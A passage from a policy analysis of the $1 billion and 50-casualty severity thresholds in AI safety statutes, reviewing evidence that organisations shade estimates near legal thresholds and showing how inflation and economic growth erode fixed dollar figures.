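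Nobody in this debate has plotted the agencies' estimates to see whether they cluster just below $100 million. Two recent changes to the threshold would make such a study more convincing. President Biden raised it to $200 million in April 2023, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* explains, and President Trump restored it to $100 million in 2025. If agencies lower their estimates to stay under the threshold, a cluster just below $100 million should have faded after the first change and returned after the second.

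*Economically significant rules*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, counts 243 rules in the pipeline at the restored $100 million line and 222 in Biden's last year, when the line was $200 million. Halving the line should have added every rule between $100 million and $200 million, yet the total rose by only 21. This fits Katzen's memory that few rules are near the line, but the support is weak because the two administrations wrote very different rules.

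Overall, the rulemaking evidence shows a clear incentive and credible recollections that agencies acted on it. It doesn't establish how often they did.

### Forecasts of what a contract will cost

Evidence from public procurement is stronger and also concerns forecasts. Before a Czech public body invites bids, its officials estimate the contract's value, and that estimate determines how open the competition must be. Palguta's *Nonlinear Incentive Schemes and Corruption in Public Procurement* examines Czech contracts from 2005 to 2010 and finds that the estimates bunched sharply below the legal thresholds, where officials had more freedom to restrict who could bid.

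A cluster in one period might have some other cause, so Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, used a reform that created new thresholds below which public bodies could choose in advance which firms to invite. Their earlier version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, explains that comparing contract values before and after the reform separates the effect of the thresholds from stable features of the market, such as a preference for round prices. After the reform, contracts bunched just below the new thresholds. Manipulated contracts were about three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

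The cluster was clearest for construction and services, and weaker for goods. One likely reason is that outsiders can look up the market price of a computer or a truck, while the cost of a building depends on assumptions about materials, labor and delays. Estimates of AI harm are more like building costs, because they also depend on assumptions.

Who makes the estimate also seems to matter. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, found substantial bunching below thresholds in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed officials. Administrations led by elected officials had the same thresholds and did not manipulate values this way. A strong incentive at a threshold therefore does not produce the same behavior everywhere, and some AI developers may respond to the statutory figures much more than others.

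The main weakness of these studies is that bunching identifies a group of contracts but doesn't show which of them had shaded estimates. Some officials near the line probably made the project itself smaller. Others may have wanted to avoid a slow procedure that would not have benefited the public, and Coviello and colleagues accept that limits on discretion can make government work worse. The studies are still good evidence that people shade forecasts when they make the forecast themselves and a lower number gives them more freedom.

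### Deaths and damage counted after an accident

AI statutes also apply their thresholds to harm that has already happened. The nearest equivalent is probably China's system for classifying workplace accidents, which, like the AI statutes, counts either casualties or financial loss. An accident belongs to the highest class for which it meets any one of three criteria.

| Class | Deaths | Injuries | Economic loss (yuan) | Who investigates |
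|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | The State Council, China's cabinet |
| Serious | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50–99 million | Provincial government |
| Major | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10–49 million | Prefecture government |
| Normal | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Less than 10 million | County government |

*Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) examines 180 coal-mining accidents that someone had tried to hide, drawing on official reports, court judgments and news articles. In 27 of them, the mine admitted to the accident but understated the deaths. The false number lowered the accident's severity class by one in 25 of these cases and by two in the other two. An explosion at the Babao mine in 2013 killed 36 people, but the first report gave the number as 29. A gas explosion in Hunan in 2017 killed 10, but the report gave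 the number as 9.

Those two numbers are hard to explain as mistakes, because each is the highest count that avoids the next class. Other false counts matched the class limits less closely. One mine reported 19 of its 36 deaths, and another reported 8 of 30. Local officials had helped to conceal four of the five accidents that killed 30 or more people.

The sample contains only failed coverups, so it cannot show how common the practice is. In the other 153 cases, 85% of the sample, the people responsible tried to hide the accident altogether, so a researcher who looked only for bunching below the line would have missed them.

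Yearly limits on accidental deaths in Chinese provinces led to bunching in the reported totals. In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Ray Fisman said that many provinces reported totals exactly at their limit or just under it. In his example, a province would report 1,300 deaths but not 1,301. The cluster was absent as late as the third quarter and appeared only when the final count was due. Better safety could have reduced deaths in the last months of the year, but it could hardly have brought so many totals to the limit or just under it.

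*Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu, 2023) complicates this account. Liu compared Chinese provinces before and after death caps began in 2004, using 13,350 accidents from 2000 to 2005. If officials had turned three-death accidents into two-death ones to keep them in the lowest class, two-death accidents should have increased. In the model with the most controls, three-death accidents fell by about 44% and two-death accidents by about 35%, although the estimate for two-death accidents is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both fell clearly in other versions of the model.

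That pattern does not look like officials leaving one death out of the count. It could mean that safety improved, or that officials hid both kinds of accident completely. The result covers mostly earlier years and a different line, so it does not contradict Fisman's, but it is a reason not to assume that every death limit leads to false counts near it.

American railroads also underreported accidents, but for a more mundane reason. They must report any train accident that causes more than a set amount of damage to track and equipment, which was a few thousand dollars in the 1980s. *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined five railroads. It found that 52 of the 532 unreported accidents it reviewed were above the threshold. Of 521 unreported injuries, 61 should have been reported, even though the rules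 exempted minor cuts, burns and splinters that needed only one-time treatment.

The auditors mostly blamed poor procedures. Safety offices used estimates staff made at the scene and never updated them when the repair shops worked out the true cost. In 171 accidents the auditors checked, the reports understated the damage by 52%, or $3.5 million in all. That averages about $20,000 per accident, several times the reporting threshold. One railroad used the repair-shop figures and reported accurately.

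The audit covered five chosen companies rather than a random sample, and the auditors did not test for a cluster below the line. But it shows that companies can greatly underreport harm without any sign of deliberate evasion. The problem may well have lasted, because railroads still supplied much of the data themselves in 2015, and a later federal audit, described in Informed Infrastructure's *FRA Has Taken Steps To Improve Safety Data Reporting*, found that the regulator had no standard procedures for its compliance audits.

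If early damage estimates for cyberattacks are also too low, even an honest developer will at first fail to report some reportable attacks.

### Mergers and company size

Merger law is further from AI harms, but it applies to commercial companies with a great deal of money at stake. American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a merger above a certain value. In 2001, Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, which exempted many deals that had previously required notice. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) compares the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required it. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply.

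Companies bought rivals that they would otherwise have left alone, rather than merely describing the same mergers differently. The study's weakness is that other changes around 2001, such as the end of the dot-com boom, may have affected small and large mergers differently, though these would have to explain why the increase was concentrated among competitors.

In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40% more deals just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would predict. The threshold now changes every year with the size of the economy, so a preference for one round number is unlikely to explain the cluster. Deals in the cluster also tended to have contract terms that left more room to assign a low value. This suggests that companies often adjusted the valuation rather than the business they were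 buying, but the terms are indirect evidence, and some buyers may simply have bargained for a lower price.

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, a drug company bought a potential competitor and then stopped developing its product. They found that these acquisitions were disproportionately common just below the notification threshold. This finding is less secure than the finding that such acquisitions occur, because only a small part of the sample was close to the threshold. Still, it suggests that the deals companies have most reason to hide are among those most likely to be just below a line.

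Laws that apply only to companies of a certain size are less relevant to severity thresholds, because they resemble coverage thresholds, such as the $500 million in revenue that makes an AI developer "large". In France, many labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and far more firms have 49 employees than there would be if firm sizes were distributed smoothly. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used data on nearly all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would.

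That estimate depends on firms really staying small. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier had found in 2010 that the cluster was much fainter in French payroll records than in tax records, so some firms were probably reporting 49 employees while having more on the payroll. Comparing the two sets of records for the same companies separates, at least roughly, real changes in firm size from changes only in reporting.

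### What carries over to AI developers

The same statistical test will not work for AI catastrophes, because there will be too few of them. If developers' behavior raised the number of incidents just below the $1 billion line by 40%, as in the merger study, a researcher would need about 55 expected incidents costing between $800 million and $1 billion to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Anterola and colleagues' estimates imply about one extra successful attack through a software supplier every three years. With their average loss of $500 million and a wide lognormal spread (σ = 1), about 5% of these attacks would fall in that range, so it would take roughly 3,000 years to collect 55.

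Forecasts are more frequent. If ten large developers each assessed five risks every quarter, they would produce 200 forecasts a year, and a cluster near the threshold might become visible within a decade. But many of those would be one company updating its forecast for the same risk, which adds little information. Many would also be confidential or give no dollar figure.

A bigger difference is how easily estimates can be audited. An inspector can compare a contract estimate with the final invoice, or a damage estimate made beside the track with the repair bill. There is no similar record for checking a forecast of a catastrophe that never happens, so AI developers probably have more freedom than Czech officials had. *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (Raso, 2019) found that federal agencies skipped required procedures more often as the threat of a lawsuit declined, and did so for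 more than 90% of rules where the threat was low. Some of those rules may have qualified for an exemption anyway, but the trend supports the idea that weak checks encourage avoidance.

Repeated contact with a regulator can discourage gaming of a threshold. Mendelson and Wiener argue that OIRA sees an agency's rules year after year, so it can notice when the agency repeatedly splits them and respond. Arbuckle likewise thought that agencies classified some rules honestly to keep their credibility. There are few large AI developers, and California normally receives their summaries of internal risk every three months, so a company that always reported convenient estimates might attract suspicion. But OIRA can reclassify a rule over the agency's objection, while California's emergency office has no similar power over a developer's estimate.

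The studies support some predictions about AI developers better than others.

| Prediction | Most relevant evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| When a harm could be on either side of the line and crossing it is costly, estimates will lean toward the cheaper side | Palguta and Pertold; Coviello and colleagues; Kepler, Naiker and Stewart | Supported for the direction, but not for the size |
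| Early reports will often understate damage, even without bad faith | GAO | Supported, though by one old audit |
| Developers will describe one incident as several | Arbuckle's recollections, against the null result of Acs and Cameron | Plausible |
| Developers will falsify counts of deaths | Yang and colleagues; Fisman | Barely plausible where victims, hospitals and a free press can count too |
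| Developers will build riskier systems if the severity figure rises | Wollmann | Plausible only if scrutiny restrains them now |
| Developers will overstate a harm to gain a liability shield | Five EPA rules first classified too high | Plausible, with almost no direct evidence |

The first prediction has the best support because the same pattern appears in several countries and in both public and private bodies, and the Czech reform makes other explanations unlikely. However, the effect depends on how burdensome the avoided requirement is. The officials and companies in those studies avoided a tender or an antitrust review, whereas an AI developer in California mostly avoids disclosure, so its response may be small.

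The last row is more speculative. *OIRA Avoidance* suggests that an agency might volunteer for review when it expects a lawsuit, because a thorough analysis would help it in court. The same logic applies to seeking the shield in Illinois's SB 3444. However, the five EPA rules could just as easily reflect honest overestimates.

With so few cases, the best evidence about AI developers may come from comparing drafts, as the student note tried to do for federal rules. Suppose auditors found 12 risks that crossed the threshold between a developer's first internal estimate and its published one, and 10 of them moved below it. If movement in either direction were equally likely, 10 or more would move below it only about 2% of the time. This would not prove bad faith, because developers add safeguards as they work, and good safeguards also lower estimates. The auditors would have to check whether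 the model had changed between the two estimates or only the way of counting.

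## What inflation does to a fixed dollar figure

In the earlier comparison, a developer did not have to report a $990 million attack on payment companies. Prices rose by about 4% between September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed California's Act, and October 2026. If the attack cost $990 million at the start of that period, the same destruction would have cost about $1.03 billion by the end, and the developer would have had to report it only because prices had risen.

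### How fast the figure loses value

Suppose a legislature writes a dollar figure *T* into a statute and prices then rise at a yearly rate *r*. After *t* years, the figure's real value, meaning what it would buy at the original prices, is

*T* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

At 3% inflation, $1 billion is worth about $744 million in today's money after 10 years and $554 million after 20. Its purchasing power halves in about 23 years.

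| Yearly inflation | Real value of $1 billion after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Years until it halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $820 million | $673 million | $552 million | 35 |
| 3% | $744 million | $554 million | $412 million | 23 |
| 4.2% | $663 million | $439 million | $291 million | 17 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess for the long run, because American consumer prices rose by almost exactly 3% a year on average between early 1981 and early 2025. But inflation can be much higher than that for a decade. If prices rose as they did from 1972 to 1982, $1 billion would be worth about $433 million after ten years.

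Consumer prices rose 3.9% in the 13 months after California adopted its $1 billion figure. The main official index stood at 324.8 in September 2025 and 337.5 in October 2026, the latest month that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has published. So the $1 billion is now worth about $962 million in September 2025 money.

The result depends slightly on the starting month and the index. The index was 324.1 in November 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *Consumer Price Index for November 2025* (2025), and has risen 4.1% in the 11 months since then. A narrower index for urban wage earners, which was 317.4 in the same month (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), has risen 4.3%. Most of the increase came in the first half of that period. Prices in May 2026 were 4.2% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index CPI MAY 2026* (2026), and the table's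 last row assumes that rate continues.

These indexes track the prices of things households buy, such as food and rent. The cost of replacing servers or restoring deleted data may rise faster or more slowly, so the indexes give only a rough idea of how quickly the cost of a given attack rises toward the threshold.

### Which way the law moves

Inflation broadens a law that has a fixed severity threshold, though people often assume that a law grows weaker as its dollar figure loses value. The duty applies only when harm exceeds the figure, so as the real value of $1 billion falls, smaller harms exceed it and the duty covers more.

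In the hosting-company example, restoring the data after the first wave of deletions would cost $900 million. At 3% inflation, restoring the same data would cost more than $1 billion in the fourth year, so the developer could no longer keep the risk below the threshold by not counting the second wave and the lost sales.

Uncertain forecasts shift more gradually. Take an attack with a median loss of $500 million at today's prices and the wide spread used earlier (σ = 1). If the attack happens, the chance that its loss exceeds the statutory figure is 24% today, 35% after ten years of 3% inflation and 46% after twenty. A developer that treats a risk as material only when this chance is at least one in three could leave the attack out of its framework now but would have to include it in ten years.

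The extra reporting would probably be a light burden. Anterola and colleagues' estimates for attacks through software suppliers, combined with the wide spread, imply that AI would add one loss above $1 billion about every 25 years. After 20 years of 3% inflation, it would add one about every 10 years, if the attacks became no more frequent.

Inflation lowers the threshold in real terms without new legislation, which will please anyone who thinks that $1 billion is too high for a reporting duty, as Arnold and Llerena's criticism implies. But at 3% inflation, it would take 78 years for $1 billion to fall to $100 million in today's money, and the intrusion at Hugging Face caused far less damage than that.

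Inflation also broadens any other provision that a legislature ties to the figure. An attack that would do $600 million of damage at today's prices is too small to justify an emergency order under the draft FRONTIER Act. After 20 years of 3% inflation, the same attack would do about $1.08 billion of damage, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue one. A judge's power under Anthropic's draft bill would grow in the same way.

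The U.S. House of Representatives text also makes these emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. As inflation lowered the real threshold, more cases would have to go through that procedure, with its hearings and time limits. The bill would also stop states from imposing new disclosure duties on developers about catastrophic risks, so states would have less room to write their own rules as more risks met the definition.

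Inflation also widens liability shields that depend on a fixed dollar threshold. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for outside verifiers has only one exception, for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. If the $600 million attack happened today, a company that lost its data could still try to sue a careless verifier. In 20 years, the same real loss would exceed the Act's $1 billion threshold, and the verifier would be immune. The shield for developers in Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have widened in the same way, because its property threshold was also a fixed $1 billion.

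Inflation makes a fixed damage threshold cover more harms, but it also makes fixed penalties lighter. With 3% annual inflation, California's maximum of $1 million per violation will be worth about $554,000 in today's money after 20 years. If a false estimate saves a developer $500,000 today, California's fine alone can cancel out the gain if the state has a 50% chance of proving the violation. After 20 years, the same saving would be about $903,000 in that year's dollars, and the state would need a 90% chance.

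Inflation lowers the real value of the dollar threshold but does not affect the casualty threshold, which 51 injured people would meet at any price level. After about 23 years of 3% inflation, the $20 million of property damage that now corresponds to one casualty would be worth $10 million in today's money, which is the ratio in California's July 2025 draft.

The next table applies this to the main dollar amounts in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

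| Amount | Where it applies | Effect of rising prices | Adjustment without a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in property damage | All four texts | Smaller harms count, so duties widen; in the FRONTIER Act, emergency powers and verifiers' immunity widen too | None |
| $500 million in yearly revenue | Three states | More developers count as "large" | None |
| $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | FRONTIER Act | More developers count as "large" | An official may raise both |
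| $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | FRONTIER Act | More developers count as "very large" and need an outside verifier | An official may raise both |
| Maximum penalty of $1 million per violation | California | Weaker deterrent | None |
| Maximum penalty of $1 million, then $3 million | New York and Illinois | Weaker deterrent | None |
| $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | New York and Illinois | Weaker deterrent | None |
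| Civil penalties of $10,000 a day, and up to $1 million or $10 million per violation per day | FRONTIER Act | Weaker deterrent if nobody adjusts them | Probably automatic, under an older federal law |
| Criminal fine of up to $1 million for willfully violating an emergency order | FRONTIER Act | Weaker deterrent, although the maximum prison term of 10 years keeps its force | None |

Inflation weakens daily penalties less than single ones because their total also depends on how long the violation lasts. A developer that ignored an emergency order for a month could owe $300 million, which would still be a large sum after decades of inflation.

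### Who can adjust the amounts

None of the three state laws automatically adjusts its dollar figures by a published measure such as consumer prices (indexation). They require officials to review the law periodically, but the reviews differ in what they cover.

The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to report by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The third includes the $500 million revenue figure, so the department can recommend raising that figure if it no longer identifies "well-resourced" companies. The Legislature did not ask the department to review the penalties or the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the $1 billion figure, though nothing prevents the department from commenting on those amounts.

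From January 2028, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report with any recommended updates to the state's law, and the New York State Senate text does not limit which parts of the law the report may address. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency nearly the same task, starting in January 2029. Either body could recommend a new severity figure or a higher penalty, but legislators would still have to pass any change.

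New York's office can also make regulations, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. This lets it add to developers' duties, but it probably cannot raise the $1 billion to undo the effect of inflation, because an agency cannot normally replace a number that the legislature wrote into a statute.

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in allowing for inflation. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that decide who is covered, and would have to review them at least every two years. The bill names inflation among the reasons for an increase. But the power to raise thresholds by regulation does not extend to the $1 billion damage figure used to decide which harms count.

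The omission could also affect the coverage thresholds. The Under Secretary must set them to include the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. As the real value of $1 billion falls, more developers will present a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, and the Under Secretary will have less reason to raise the revenue and spending thresholds.

A 2015 law requires federal agencies to raise their civil penalties every year in line with consumer prices. It would probably cover the FRONTIER Act's civil penalties, which are most of the penalties in the bill. If so, those penalties would keep their value while inflation eroded the bill's fixed dollar figure for harm.

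Charges that recover administrative costs keep up with prices without an index, because they rise when salaries and rents do. New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and the FRONTIER Act would charge fees to cover the cost of its register of developers.

California's legislators left out an inflation index only a year after including one in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Newsom vetoed. That bill mostly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. From January 2026, the dollar amount would have risen with inflation every year, rounded to the nearest $100. The bill also tied its largest penalties to a model's training cost, so they would have grown as training became more expensive.

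Indexing the harm figure to inflation would have mattered more in SB 1047 than in the current Act. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1047* digest, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Inflation would have extended that ban by eroding a fixed figure, whereas under the 2025 Act it mostly extends paperwork requirements.

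### Two figures that outlasted their prices

Two long-standing American thresholds suggest that legislators may take decades to amend a dollar figure, even though the usual reply to worries about inflation is that they can always do so.

Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury in a currency transaction report. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972, under a 1970 law against money laundering, and it was still $10,000 in 2025. Prices had risen almost eightfold by then, so the threshold would have been about $78,000 if it had kept pace. Because it stayed fixed, the rule had come to cover transactions worth only $1,290 in 1972 money.

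As with the AI threshold, inflation widened the reporting duty. Banks and other businesses filed more than 20 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. The GAO estimated in 2024 that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have reduced filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. It also found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only about 5% of the reports filed over that decade.

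The Treasury could have fixed this without Congress, because the law lets it set the amount by regulation. Banks repeatedly asked for a higher figure, but police and prosecutors resisted because they valued the reports. In 1994, Congress told the Treasury to cut filings by at least 30% through exemptions for low-risk customers, but did not change the $10,000 threshold. Bills introduced in 2025 proposed raising it to $30,000, less than half of what full adjustment for inflation would have required.

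The second case is the $100 million threshold for major federal rules, which President Carter used in 1978 and President Reagan adopted in February 1981. It stayed the same for 42 years, although any president could have changed it by executive order. President Biden doubled it to $200 million in April 2023, but matching its 1981 value would have required about $345 million.

Biden's order also provided for adjusting the threshold every three years in line with GDP. The first adjustment, due in 2026, never happened because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That restored the $100 million threshold, which was worth about $28 million in 1981 dollars, so agencies had to analyze rules that Reagan's order would have exempted.

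Congress wrote similar figures into two laws. A 1995 law on the costs that federal rules impose on states and businesses set a threshold of $100 million and indexed it to inflation, which had raised it to $183 million by 2024. A 1996 law that lets Congress overturn major rules also uses $100 million but has no index, and Biden's order could not change that figure.

Merger law gives more reason to trust legislatures to catch up with inflation. Congress set the original notification threshold at $15 million in 1976 and raised it to $50 million effective 2001, close to the $46 million needed to match inflation. It also added the yearly adjustment that still applies.

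| Figure | Period without a change | Rise in prices over that period | Amount that would have kept its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 currency report | 1972 to at least 2025 | 7.8-fold | $78,000 |
| $100 million for major rules | 1981 to 2023 | 3.5-fold | $345 million |
| $15 million for mergers | 1976 to 2001 | 3.1-fold | $46 million |

These cases are well known mainly because the thresholds went unchanged for so long. A fair sample of dollar figures in American law would probably include many that legislators updated on time. But in the first two cases, officials could act without a vote in Congress and still waited more than 40 years. California's $1 billion figure can change only through a new statute.

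Indexing every dollar amount in an AI statute would also be politically awkward, because each side would dislike part of the amendment. Developers would gain from a higher severity threshold, which would narrow their duties, but lose from higher penalties. Safety advocates would welcome the higher penalties and oppose the higher threshold. Because each side would also gain something, indexing every amount might be a natural compromise.

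### Whether the laws will last long enough

A better reply is that AI laws will change too soon for inflation to matter. New York replaced its first RAISE Act before it took effect, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the idea of changing triggers or thresholds. If a legislature rewrites its law within five years, 3% annual inflation will have taken at most about 14% off the real value of the $1 billion. That error is small compared with the wide spread of the forecast.

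Over that period, inflation is therefore a smaller problem than the cliff effect or the framing incentive, both of which exist from a law's first day. The reply depends, however, on legislators reconsidering a law's numbers when they rewrite it, and so far they have mostly copied them. The Illinois legislature used California's $1 billion figure in the bill it passed in May 2026, although $1 billion was worth about 3% less by then than when Newsom signed California's Act. The FRONTIER Act would override much of the state laws' disclosure and reporting rules with its own but keep the damage figure at $1 billion.

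## What economic growth does to a fixed dollar figure

Even if prices did not rise, the wave of deletions at the hosting company would probably do more damage in 2036 than in 2026, because the company would have more customers and each would keep more valuable data on its servers. A price index does not measure that change, so if a legislature adjusted its $1 billion threshold only for inflation, economic growth would still push more attacks over it.

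### Adding growth to the calculation

Suppose prices rise at a yearly rate *r* and real output, meaning output after removing inflation, grows at a yearly rate *g*. The money value of the economy then grows by a factor of (1 + *r*)(1 + *g*) each year. After *t* years, a fixed figure *T* is the same share of the economy as

*T* / [(1 + *r*)(1 + *g*)]ᵗ

was at the start. With 3% inflation and about 2% real growth, the money value of the economy rises 5% a year, and $1 billion halves as a share of it in about 14 years. Inflation alone would take 23. The 5% is close to experience, since American GDP in current dollars rose about tenfold between 1980 and 2024, or a little over 5% a year.

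| Real growth | Inflation | Years until $1 billion halves as a share of the economy | Equivalent in today's economy after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 23 | $744 million | $554 million |
| About 2% | 3% | 14 | $614 million | $377 million |
| 10% | 2.5% | 5.8 | $301 million | $91 million |
| 30% | 2.5% | 2.4 | $57 million | $3 million |

The last two rows are scenarios. No large rich economy has sustained 10% real growth, but some economists think AI could make it possible by doing most of the work that now limits output. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) estimated a more than 10% chance that world growth will exceed 30% a year this century. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.7% in total over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate predates the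 systems of 2026 and depends on how many tasks AI can do profitably, so it may well be too low. The two estimates differ too much for a legislature to choose one growth rate and rely on it.

Growth also weakens the argument that AI laws will change too soon for erosion to matter. Over five years, 3% inflation erodes the figure by about 14%. Adding 2% real growth raises the loss to 22%, and the 10% scenario raises it to 45%.

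These results hold for a particular attack only if the property exposed to it grows as fast as the economy. If the hosting company gains 2% more customers a year and prices stay the same, the $900 million in damage from the first wave passes $1 billion in the sixth year. With 3% inflation as well, it passes $1 billion in the third. If the economy grew because other hosting companies opened, the damage from this attack would not change. It could also grow much faster than the economy if most businesses moved to the same few hosts, or shrink if they all kept better backups.

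### Disaster aid and the dollar per resident

Federal disaster aid shows how much difference economic growth makes, apart from inflation. In 1986 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began to judge states' requests for aid to repair public structures by dividing the estimated damage by the state's population. It would generally recommend aid if the result was at least $1 per resident. According to GAO's *Federal Disaster Assistance* (2012), FEMA had related this threshold to average personal income, then about $11,667 a year, but its officials could no longer explain how the agency had derived one from the other.

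FEMA left the $1 figure unchanged until 1999, when it began adjusting it each year for inflation but did not make up for the previous 13 years of inflation. In 1998 the agency had considered raising the figure to $1.51, but it dropped the idea after hearing from state emergency officials, whose states would have received less aid.

| Version of the threshold | Dollars per resident | Damage needed in a state of 10 million people | Declarations from 2004 to 2011 that would have fallen short |
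|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, 2012 | $1.35 | $13.5 million | – |
| Adjusted for inflation since 1986 | $2.07 | $20.7 million | 25% |
| Adjusted for personal income since 1986 (2011 value) | $3.57 | $35.7 million | 44% |

The percentages refer to 508 disaster declarations, so inflation accounts for about 127 of them and income growth beyond inflation for nearly 100 more. FEMA's threshold is an amount per resident, so it already rises with population. A fixed $1 billion threshold does not adjust for population, so the growth of the whole economy erodes it.

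The law bars FEMA from refusing aid solely because of a formula, so some of those states might have received it anyway. But the threshold seems to have been decisive in practice. GAO checked 246 declarations from 2008 to 2011, and 244 had damage estimates at or above it. The inspector general's office of FEMA's parent department, DHS OIG (2012), had also concluded that many recent disasters would have fallen short of an updated threshold.

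GAO based its percentages on what FEMA spent or expected to spend, because officials told it that estimators sometimes stop counting damage once the total reaches the threshold. The same could easily happen after a cyberattack. A developer that has found $1.1 billion of damage must already report it, and the severity threshold gives it no reason to look for another $3 billion.

Raising a threshold after years of erosion is also difficult. FEMA officials warned GAO that increasing theirs from $1.35 to $2.07 per resident in one year could leave states without enough money set aside, and they preferred to spread the increase over several years. For a state of 5 million people, the full correction would have raised the damage needed from $6.75 million to $10.35 million.

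### What the count of billion-dollar disasters measures

Another American record uses the same $1 billion figure as the AI statutes. From 1980 until it stopped updating the series in 2025, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) counted the weather and climate disasters that each cost the United States at least that much. It adjusted older losses for consumer price inflation, so general inflation should not explain a rise in the count.

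| Period | Billion-dollar disasters a year, on average |
|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.3 |
| 1990s | 5.7 |
| 2000s | 6.7 |
| 2010s | 13.1 |
| 2020–2024 | 23.0 |

NOAA's count of billion-dollar disasters rose sevenfold, and researchers disagree about why. NOAA attributed the rise to more property in exposed places, the vulnerability of that property, and climate change, which makes some kinds of extreme weather more frequent. Roger Pielke Jr. objected in *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"* (2024) that a count of economic losses cannot show a change in the climate without adjusting for growth in property. He also argued that NOAA had not documented its sources and methods well enough for others to check them. Adam Smith, who ran the count, and Richard Katz had themselves reported problems of interpretation in 2013. For example, the spread of subsidized crop insurance to poorer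 land made rising crop losses harder to explain.

A rough calculation suggests that general economic growth explains a substantial part of the rise but not most of it. Between the mid-1980s and the early 2020s, the American economy somewhat more than doubled in size after inflation. If every loss grew in proportion, and if halving a threshold doubles the number of disasters above it, the count would have risen from 3.3 a year to seven or eight. It rose to 23. However, property in some hazardous areas, such as the Florida coast, grew faster than the national economy, so growth in exposed property could explain more of the rise. The calculation doesn't show how much of the remainder is due to building in dangerous places, better records or the weather.

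The number of billion-dollar AI incidents could likewise rise by 2040 because models have become more dangerous or because more valuable property depends on computers. Adjusting the threshold for consumer prices will not separate these two causes.

### Fifty people and a billion dollars

Growth affects the severity threshold's dollar figure and its 50-person figure at very different speeds. If the population grows by 0.5% a year, the share of the population that 50 people represent will take about 139 years to halve.

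One billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million each. Federal agencies use a figure that can be compared with this, the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the current value at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. That is equivalent to 100,000 people each paying $142 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, which together would prevent one expected death.

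If each death is valued at $14.2 million, $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths, so the dollar threshold is currently harder to meet than the casualty threshold. The casualty threshold was the harder one to meet in California's July 2025 draft, which equated each casualty with $10 million.

The Department of Transportation raises its value of a statistical life as prices and real incomes rise. *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million for 2012, and it has grown by about 3.5% a year since. At that rate it will reach $20 million in 2035, and the dollar threshold will become the less demanding of the two. By 2045, $1 billion would correspond to only about 36 deaths. If incomes and prices together rose by 12.75% a year, as in the 10% growth scenario, the value would reach $20 million around 2028. It would take longer if most of the gains from AI went to the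 owners of companies and computers rather than to workers.

Serious injuries also count, which changes the comparison considerably. The department values an injury in the "serious" category of a standard medical scale at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.5 million. The statutes don't define their term, and it may cover both milder and more severe injuries.

| Casualties in the incident | Average value per casualty, 2025 | Year it reaches $20 million at 3.5% growth |
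|---|---|---|
| All deaths | $14.2 million | 2035 |
| Half deaths, half serious injuries | $7.8 million | About 2052 |
| All serious injuries | $1.5 million | About 2101 |

By this measure, 51 serious injuries are equivalent to about $76 million of property damage, yet they trigger the same duties as a loss of more than $1 billion. For incidents that mostly injure people, economic growth will narrow this gap over decades. If the mismatch is a fault in the statutes, the erosion of the dollar threshold partly corrects it.

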